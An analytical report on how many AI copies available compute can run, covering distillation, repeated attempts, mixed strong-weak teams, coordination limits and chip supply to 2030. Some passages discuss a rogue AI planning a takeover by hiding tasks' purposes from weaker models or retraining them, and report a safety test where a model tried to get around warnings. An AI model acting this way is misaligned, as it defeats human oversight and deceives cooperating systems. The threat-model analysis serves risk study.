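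Alibaba's later Qwen 3.5 models also differ in total size, with 397 billion parameters in one and 35 billion in the other. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI gives the larger model 146.1 and the smaller one 144.9. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores 156.1, while its mini version scores 148.7 and its nano version 146.2. The gap between GPT-5.4 and mini is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

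The index has error margins of several points, so the true gap between the two Qwen models could be much larger than 1.2 points. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so these models may be weaker in real work than their scores suggest.

Small models can also run outside data centres. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. That is still the latest study of consumer cards listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The smaller Qwen 3.5 model, released in February 2026, is consistent with that finding. At 4 bits, it uses about 18 GB of the card's 32 GB, and OpenAI's o3 had already achieved a higher ECI score ten months earlier. Home computers are badly suited to sharing the work of running V4 Pro, but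 a single computer with such a card could run a model of this size alone.

### Training a small model on a large one's answers

In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller "student" to predict those answers token by token. A developer who owns the teacher can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it didn't choose, which contain extra information.

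In January 2025, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on answers from its reasoning model R1, which raised the Qwen model's GPQA Diamond score from 47% to 62%. A model with 14 billion parameters trained the same way reached only 48%. In May, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 61% because DeepSeek used an updated R1 and a better starting model.

A chip can hold as many copies of the distilled 32B model as of the original if their contexts are equally long. But the distilled model writes long reasoning before it answers, so each copy finishes fewer tasks per hour.

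AI companies try to stop competitors from distilling their models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and that companies also hide their models' reasoning. These defences don't stop a company from distilling its own model, and a thief with the weights could do it too, given enough hardware and training time.

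### How much ability buys how many copies

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* claims that the model "nearly matches" GPT-6 Astra on coding agents, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's token prices. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives some of OpenAI's results:

| Test | Ability | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | Sol matches Astra | About a fifth of Astra's |
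| OSWorld 2.0, offline set (computer use) | Sol is 2.1 points behind | About a seventh |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Astra leads with 68.1% | $5.47, compared with $23.80 |

If prices are proportional to chip time, the same hardware could run about five times as many copies of Sol as of Astra at the same speed. But OpenAI can change its prices without changing its hardware. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol at $10, so the ratio for the newer pair is four to one. GPT-6 Luna, an option for simple work, costs a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra.

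Open models may offer a larger gain in copies for a larger loss of ability. Li and Bye's estimates imply that the same chips can run 11 to 58 times as many copies of V4 Pro as of a frontier model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. But the leading open models may take more compute to run than V4 Pro. Kimi K3, for example, has about 75% more parameters.

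The length of the lag depends on the test. In October, Barry found a longer lag for hacking and related skills (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months as Chinese labs lose access to rented chips and find it harder to distil American models.

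A short lag between open and closed models can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but by then the leading closed model had 60.

Being a few months behind matters more on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The March agents succeeded half as often as the October agents on the shorter tasks, and little more than a third as often on the longer ones. Better tools may explain part of the improvement.

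### When more attempts make up for less ability

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^n, shows when a weaker model can make up for a lower success rate p with more attempts n. If an agent with the March success rates cost a fifth as much to run as one with the October rates, five attempts by the weaker agent would cost the same as one by the stronger agent. At least one of the five would succeed on 73% of the shorter tasks and 50% of the longer ones, compared with 46% and 35% for the stronger agent's one attempt.

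The gain shrinks if the copies all fail on the same tasks. Suppose the weaker agent had a 46% chance on half of the shorter tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average would still be 23%, but five attempts per task would solve only 48% of the shorter tasks, and more attempts could not raise that above 50%.

On ARC-AGI-1, going from six attempts per puzzle to 1,024 raised the o3 preview's score by only about 12 points. If the attempts had been independent and o3 could always recognise a correct answer, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of the puzzles.

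Someone also has to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The share of accepted answers that are right doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If the check wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers, then 75% of accepted answers are right when 23% of attempts are right, but only 9% are right when 1% of attempts are. In the second case, running more copies would produce more accepted answers, but most of them would still be wrong. Voting among the copies helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. When most copies make the same mistake, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

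Large numbers of weaker copies are well suited to writing software exploits, because an attacker can easily test each attempt on their own computer until one works. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Attempts against a live target are riskier, because a failure may alert the defenders. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and exposes the attacker with probability d, the chance of succeeding before exposure is p / (p + d), however many copies are available. With a 5% risk of exposure per attempt, an attacker who succeeds in 20% of attempts has an 80% chance of succeeding before exposure, while one who succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 17% chance.

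Long tasks are also hard for weaker models. Suppose a task has 200 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 13% of the time. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about once in 28,000 attempts, and would need around 4,100 attempts to match the stronger model's chance of finishing in one. But if software can check every step, the weaker model can repeat the steps it gets wrong, which adds only about 5% to the work. Running more copies can therefore make up for a lot of missing ability on a long task if its parts are easy to check.

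### Strong models directing weak ones

An operator can also use a few copies of a strong model to plan the work and check the results, while many copies of a cheaper model do the rest. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes Meta's Muse Ember as built for "the grunt work while a bigger model plans". Muse Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens, an eightieth of the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

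If the strong model must do a share h of the work, and the weak model costs a fraction c as much for the rest, the same hardware can do this many times as much work as it could with the strong model alone:

1 / (h + (1 − h) × c)

With h at 10%, a weak model that uses a fifth as much compute as the strong one gives a 3.6-fold gain, and one that uses a hundredth as much gives a 9.2-fold gain. Even if the weak model used no compute, the gain couldn't exceed 10-fold, because the strong model would still do a tenth of the work.

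The gain therefore depends on how much of the work the weak copies can do unaided. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. A team could leave most of the monitoring to weak copies and keep the difficult code for the strong model. But if the strong model takes as long to check the weak copies' work as to do it itself, the team gains nothing.

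Cheaper copies may also need closer supervision. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around warnings 23.5% of the time, compared with 17.4% for Astra.

### Which copies a chip shortage would limit

Weaker models are already good enough for a lot of paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. PYMNTS reports in *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. A compute shortage that allowed only a few million frontier copies would still allow tens of millions of weaker ones, so it would do little to prevent large-scale hacking with known methods or the automation of routine office work.

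The shortage would matter much more for work that depends on long chains of reasoning and is hard to check, such as choosing a research direction or planning a takeover that has to succeed the first time. Extra copies of a weaker model add little to such work. Mixed teams reduce the problem by using the strong copies only for the hardest steps, but the number of strong copies still limits how many of these projects can run at once.

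A rogue AI would also need the weaker copies to cooperate. A quantized copy of itself has nearly the same weights and would probably have the same aims. An open model trained by another company may have quite different aims, and could refuse a task or report it. The rogue AI could hide the purpose of each task or retrain the open model, but retraining takes hardware and time. Li and Bye's figure of 1.9 billion copies of V4 Pro therefore shows how much labour from weaker models the hardware could support, but a frontier system couldn't count on all of those copies to cooperate.

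## What additional copies add

Estimates of worker-equivalents multiply one copy's output by the number of copies. This is reasonable for separate jobs, since ten million copies can answer ten times as many customers as one million can. But on a joint project, such as designing a better AI model or planning a takeover, ten times as many copies rarely produce ten times the result.

### Steps that have to wait

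Some steps can't start until others finish, however many copies are available. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer architecture, gives the largest possible speedup for such a job:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / S)

- f is the share of the job that goes faster.
- S is how many times faster that share goes. If copies divide it perfectly, S is the number of copies.

Suppose copies can divide 95% of a job among themselves, but the other 5% must be done in sequence. Ten copies would finish the job 6.9 times as fast as one copy, 100 copies 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 copies 19.6 times as fast. No number of copies could finish it more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential steps would still take the same amount of time.

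*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), a blog post about scientific progress, applies the formula to AI that speeds up only some of a scientist's work. If 40% of the work goes 90 times faster, the whole job goes 1.65 times faster, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67. The calculation is simplistic, as its author concedes, because it assumes the bottlenecks stay the same as AI improves.

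### Diminishing returns

Economists often use a different formula for research:

output ∝ W^λ

Here W is the number of worker-equivalents on the project, and λ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how well they work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the workers doubles the output. At λ = 0.5, four times as many workers produce twice the output, ten times as many produce 3.2 times the output, and 100 times as many produce ten times the output. A million worker-equivalents are about 100 times the staff of the frontier labs, so at λ = 0.5 they would do research about ten times as fast as that staff, if they had enough of everything else.

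The value of λ for AI researchers is largely guesswork. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a forum post, assumes that λ is 0.7 as a team grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers and 0.3 as it grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Under these values, the initial fivefold increase makes research 3.1 times faster, and the fiftyfold increase that follows speeds it up by only another factor of 3.2.

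### Duplication, blind spots and messages

One reason for diminishing returns is that copies repeat each other's work. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally promising ideas and each copy picks one at random. On average, N copies try this many different ideas:

1,000 × (1 − 0.999^N)

If each copy independently picks one of 1,000 ideas at random, 100 copies will try about 95 different ideas on average, 1,000 copies will try about 632, and 10,000 copies will try nearly all of them. The last tenfold increase in copies raises the number of ideas tried by a factor of only 1.6. A shared list of claimed ideas would prevent the overlap, but once every idea has a copy working on it, further copies have nothing new to try.

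Identical copies may do worse than this, because they tend to favour the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of N copies is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between copies' opinions is 0.2, 1,000 copies are worth about five independent opinions, and adding more copies never raises that number above five. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

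As the team grows, communication also takes up more of its effort. Ten copies form 45 pairs, and 1,000 copies form almost 500,000, so they can't all keep each other informed. A hierarchy needs far fewer links. If each planner directs ten others, six levels of planners are enough to direct a million workers. But each level has to summarise the work of the level below, so the planner at the top may never see a detail that matters.

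### Small teams in controlled tests

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task. They organised the teams in four ways:

- agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them
- a coordinator gave out subtasks and checked the results
- agents debated with each other until they agreed
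- a coordinator directed agents who could also talk to each other

The researchers, from Google and MIT, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave every arrangement the same tools and about the same total token budget. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
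| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average across all the tests, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Financial analysis suited teams because it divides easily. One agent can study the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator combines the results. In Minecraft, each step changes what the player can do next. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, and only the third did anything necessary.

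Coordination added many turns to each task. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, compared with 28 for a team with a coordinator and 44 for a team with both a coordinator and direct discussion. Doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of turns. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though office tasks were a partial exception.

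These results are weak evidence about very large projects. The budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each member of a four-agent team had about 1,200, whereas a company with spare chips would give every new copy its own budget. Kim and colleagues also tested at most nine agents at once. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, results improved up to seven agents and then got worse.

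### Larger software projects

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment from February 2026 with a much larger budget. In two weeks, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. They produced 140 million output tokens and 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder. This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because every agent could pick a different one. Then the agents moved on to one giant task, compiling the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

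Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an established compiler. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the new compiler had handled, so each agent could look for a different bug. In Amdahl's terms, this moved work from the sequential part of the job to the part that copies can share. But the method required a finished compiler, and a project that is the first of its kind would have nothing similar to compare against.

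Towards the end of work on the compiler, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults but didn't fully succeed, and thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. More copies of the same model probably wouldn't have changed that.

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has run much larger teams. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes hundreds of agents building a web browser from scratch. At first, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file that only one agent could edit at a time. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then split the agents into planners, which divided up the project, and workers, which completed tasks without talking to each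 other.

In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin asks whether ten times the computing power can produce ten times the useful output. Two of Cursor's quality controls got in the way. Cursor had one agent combine all the others' work, but hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it. Cursor also required perfect code before every commit (a saved change to the project), so one typo could halt the whole system while many agents rushed to fix it. Cursor dropped both controls and accepted a small, steady rate of errors.

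The final system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. The software developer Simon Willison, who interviewed Cursor's engineer, reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. He puts the project's total at nearly 30,000 commits, which would take only 30 hours at the peak rate. Either the system ran far below its peak for most of the week, or much of the work never reached the published project. Lin says that the system's token output grew in proportion to its size, but tokens measure effort, and he doesn't report how much sooner a larger team would finish the browser.

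Ordinary computer hardware was another limit, because hundreds of agents compiling code at the same time overloaded the disks. Dividing a later version of the browser into many self-contained parts cut compile time and made the system several times faster.

### Whether coordination can keep up

Carlini's use of GCC and Cursor's planners are examples of what Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, calls "parallelization technology", meaning any tool or method that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. He thinks formulas like W^λ overstate what very large teams can do, because they imply that enough workers could make progress at any speed. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. A good simulator would raise this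 limit by letting them test more changes at once. At any given time, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research effort or the technology for using it in parallel.

New AI copies can begin with the same weights and context, so unlike people they don't need years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects these advantages to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. He adds that AI models presumably won't leave to start a competitor, and that developers could eventually train copies to think more differently from each other than people do. But some limit would remain, and if the number of copies grows fast enough, progress may eventually depend on how quickly coordination improves.

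The limit on teamwork could have its largest effect after AI takes over AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models this loop as:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of the software.
- E is the research effort, which grows in proportion to A once research is fully automated.
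- β is how quickly improvements become harder to find.
- λ is the same measure of parallel work as before.

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. If the difference is 0.39 and the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months. If copies worked together less well and the difference were 0.19, the tenfold rise would take about 33 months. If λ fell below β, growth would slow. The model does not include shortages of chips or data.

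Under Trammell's limit, the result depends on how fast parallelization technology improves, as well as on λ and β. If it improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual prediction holds. If it lags behind research effort but improves faster than the rest of technology, progress still explodes, only later. If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion.

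*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough. But that result concerns how quickly AI takes over more tasks, so it doesn't settle how many copies can usefully share one task.

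Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could see at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

### Researchers and experiments compete for chips

AI researchers need chips to train and test models, so a company that uses more chips to run copies has fewer left for experiments. Suppose copies and experiments matter equally, and the company gives a share x of its chips to copies. A simple formula for its research speed is:

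speed ∝ √(x × (1 − x))

Raising the share of chips that run copies from 20% to 50% gives the company 2.5 times as many copies but makes research only 25% faster. At 80%, it has four times as many copies as at 20% but a quarter as many chips for experiments, so research is no faster. The best share would differ if copies and experiments didn't matter equally, but beyond some point extra copies would still slow research.

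Companies are already shifting chips to running copies. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate. Companies can also run more copies on the same chips by making models that need less compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this to population growth, and finds that in its model a fixed population of AI researchers can't sustain exponential growth.

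*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes three hypothetical companies that use the same total compute. The last column below shows that total divided by working time.

| Company | Researchers | Working time each | Computing in total, H100-years | H100-years per researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | 10 million | 650,000 |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | 10 million | 2,500 |
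| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | 10 million | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI copies think 50 times as fast as people. The post argues that SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp with the same computing power, so AutomatedCorp should achieve much more. Its author's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. If only thinking mattered, 50 times the speed and a 3.2-fold gain from the number of copies would make progress about 160 times as fast, before counting the copies' higher quality. The guess of 20 therefore already allows for a severe shortage of chips for experiments.

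The shortage could be worse than that. A commenter on the post objected that progress depends on experiments with models close to the size of the best ones, and doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on a model as small as 2019's GPT-2. The author replied that the copies could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments near that size. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances in algorithms and found that the largest ones took a lot of computing to develop and test, which gives the objection some support.

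The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected the time experiments take to limit progress, even with plenty of AI labour. But they thought AI could learn much more from the same chips by designing better experiments, catching subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early. They guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were.

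### Faster copies or more copies

Extra copies speed up only the work that a team can divide, while faster copies also speed up thinking that must be done in sequence. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 days of sequential thinking, 60 days of thinking that copies can divide, and 20 days of waiting for experiments. Extra copies would shorten only the 60 days, and faster copies would shorten all 80 days of thinking.

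| Change | Sequential thinking | Divisible thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 days | 60 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| Ten times as many copies | 20 days | 6 days | 20 days | 46 days |
| Copies ten times as fast | 2 days | 6 days | 20 days | 28 days |
| Both | 2 days | 0.6 days | 20 days | 22.6 days |

Speed is clearly better here, but it also takes more hardware per copy. To compare the two on the same chips, suppose that thinking is the only limit. Making every copy v times faster is then like giving the same team v times as long, so a team of N copies makes progress at a rate proportional to:

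v × N^λ

In AI 2027's hardware example, the same chips can run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are each 30 times faster. At λ = 0.5, the smaller group progresses about 1.4 times as fast as the larger one. At λ = 0.7, it progresses less than half as fast. The two groups progress equally fast when λ is about 0.56.

The last bit of speed is rarely worth the number of copies given up for it. In Erdil's figures for DeepSeek-V3, making each copy 1.85 times faster cuts the number of copies per chip by a factor of 64. For a joint project, that trade increases output only if λ is below about 0.15, which would mean that doubling the number of copies adds barely 10% to the output.

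## How fast the supply of hardware can grow to 2030

More chips would ease the trade-off between running AI copies faster and running more of them. But each new AI data centre needs memory, processors, chip packaging, power and money, and the scarcest of these limits how fast capacity can grow.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has been the scarcest since then. Epoch AI expects memory to stay scarce through 2027 and advanced processors to become harder to get over the next few years. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said he expected the machines that print chip patterns to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029.

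### Memory

Three companies make nearly all HBM. SK Hynix had 58% of the market by revenue in early 2026, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each, according to CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029*. HBM sales rose from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. In December 2025, Micron forecast that they would reach $100 billion by 2028, growing about 40% a year.

Epoch AI found that the four largest US designers of AI chips already took more than 90% of the HBM supply in 2025. They therefore can't get much more by outbidding other HBM buyers. But memory makers can switch production to HBM from memory for phones and PCs, which Patel says still account for more than half of memory demand. The switch reduces total memory output because a wafer yields only about a quarter as much HBM as ordinary memory. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion a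 year to 500 or 600 million in 2027 as memory prices rise.

The supply of memory for AI can grow faster than total memory output if AI takes a larger share of production. Micron expects shipments of memory and storage chips to grow by a little over 20% a year for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron projects tightening RAM shortages through 2028 as it generates record profit*. That would make total output about 1.5 times as large. If AI's share also rose from 40% to 60% (assumed figures), its supply would grow about 2.3-fold, or 50% a year.

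New factories will take longer to help. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, which take about two years to finish. Micron plans to open new ones in 2028, but VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* reports that the company expects no immediate relief from them. SK Hynix's HBM plant in Indiana should begin volume production in the third quarter of 2029.

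Micron's chief executive expects memory supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until the end of 2030, and repeated this forecast in October (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Both companies profit from high prices. Micron forecast a gross margin of 86% for its next quarter, and a class action accuses all three HBM makers of acting together to restrict the supply of ordinary memory.

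Other observers see a risk of too much memory. In *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, Wang (2026) reports that some investors worry record spending on data centres could end in oversupply. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Howell (2026) also raises the possibility of overcapacity.

Customers' commitments are better evidence than either side's forecasts. Micron has long-term agreements worth $100 billion (Levi Li, 2026, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*). Customers have already committed to most of its 2027 output (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*), and some have offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. These commitments make a shortage through 2027 very likely, but a shortage in 2030 is much less certain because several new factories will be running by then.

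### Processors and packaging

Processor supply had more slack in 2025. Chipmakers produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for that year's chips, and the four big designers used about 12% of them. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so AI companies could get more wafers by paying higher prices.

That slack is shrinking, especially for 3 nm, the newest manufacturing process, which Nvidia's Rubin chips use. Patel says that when Google asked the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer at most 5 to 10% extra for 2026. A new processor factory takes two to three years to build. SemiAnalysis reports that the big cloud companies would spend more if factories could make enough processors and memory.

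Packaging, which joins the processor and its HBM, has expanded much faster. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. The research firm TrendForce expected 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a later TrendForce report that the packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% over 2026. Packaging capacity is still short, but it no longer looks like the slowest part of the supply chain.

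### The lithography limit

Both processors and memory depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them in volume. Patel estimates how much AI hardware they could support:

- One gigawatt of Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory.
- Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
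- A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
- One gigawatt a year therefore needs about 3.5 machines.

Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines when Patel spoke. ASML was making about 70 a year, and he expects it to make a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 machines, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year.

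Higher prices wouldn't quickly raise production of ASML's EUV machines. Making the chips for a gigawatt data centre takes about 3.5 machines, which at $300 to $400 million each cost about $1.2 billion, a small sum next to the data centre's $50 billion cost. But the work is highly specialised. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Carl Zeiss make the mirrors, and ASML has to take each finished machine apart, fly it to the customer and spend months putting it back together.

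The 200 GW figure is a rough ceiling. It assumes every EUV machine makes chips for AI, though phones and other computers will need some of the output. It also leaves out improvements in the machines' speed. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells in three dimensions around 2030, which would need fewer EUV passes per bit. Even so, the ceiling is about seven to ten times the 20 to 30 GW that Patel expected the industry to add in 2026, so lithography is unlikely to limit growth before the last years of the decade. In 2026 and 2027, the bigger problem is a lack of factories to put the machines in.

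### Power and construction

Some writers think power will run short first. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website, argues that grid connections, permits and transmission lines take years however much a company spends. Patel disagrees, at least for the United States. The three companies that make the most efficient gas turbines have long waiting lists, but data centres can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He counts 16 suppliers of gas-powered equipment, with combined orders for hundreds of gigawatts.

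These sources cost more than the grid, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. By Patel's figures, doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour, and few owners would leave a scarce chip idle to avoid that increase.

Patel's argument is weaker on labour. The 1.2 GW site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel accepts that labour is a serious constraint, but expects factories in Asia to ship large, ready-made sections of data centres to reduce the work on site. He also acknowledges that construction delays have kept some cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they promised.

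Power and construction problems seem more likely to delay chips by months than to set a firm limit on their total supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Power therefore doesn't seem to have stopped the largest projects so far.

### How earlier forecasts have done

In 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, a US electricity research institute, projected that AI could plausibly have more than 100 GW of capacity worldwide by 2030, including over 50 GW in the United States. They started from about 5 GW in the United States, or 10 GW worldwide, assuming that the country had half the world's capacity. By July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. Dudov, relaying Epoch AI's data, puts the figure at about 30 GW. The 2025 and 2026 figures may not measure exactly the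 same thing, but from 30 GW, AI would need to grow only about 30% a year to reach 100 GW by the end of 2030.

Epoch AI's September 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year. It grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Micron also expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sales to reach $100 billion sooner than it previously forecast.

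So far, these forecasts have been too low. But they have been tested against only a year or so of a boom, and a slump like the one in memory chips in 2023 could still make them too high.

### Three paths to 2030

The number of copies this hardware can run also depends on how much of it goes to inference. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power. McKinsey's *The future AI workload* projects that inference will take more than half of AI computing by 2030.

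The paths below start from about 40 GW at the end of 2026, which is 30 GW in mid-2026 plus half a year of construction at Patel's rate. Inference capacity grows with total power, the work each watt can do, and the share of hardware used for inference:

capacity multiple = power multiple × work-per-watt multiple × inference-share multiple

| Path | Power added each year | Yearly growth in work per watt | Inference share in 2030 |
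|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 GW throughout | 1.25-fold | One-third |
| Middle | 35 GW in 2027, rising 40% a year to 96 GW in 2030 | 1.4-fold | One-half |
| High | 39 GW in 2027, rising to 150 GW in 2030 | 1.5-fold | Two-thirds |

The low path assumes that investment stops growing and that operators keep old chips longer. The middle path is possible if AI keeps taking memory that would otherwise go into consumer devices. The middle path's growth in work per watt comes from *AI in 2030*, where computing power grows 2.3-fold a year and energy use 1.6-fold. The high path would require three-quarters of the output that Patel thinks EUV machines could support in 2030, and much faster construction. In all three paths, the inference share starts at one-third in 2026 and changes steadily.

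| Path | Total power, 2028 | Total power, 2030 | Inference capacity, 2028 | Inference capacity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 GW | 120 GW | 3 times late 2026 | 7 times late 2026 |
| Middle | 120 GW | 290 GW | 8 times | 42 times |
| High | 140 GW | 390 GW | 12 times | 98 times |

If half the hardware already runs inference, as at OpenAI, the middle path gives 28 times the 2026 inference capacity in 2030, instead of 42 times.

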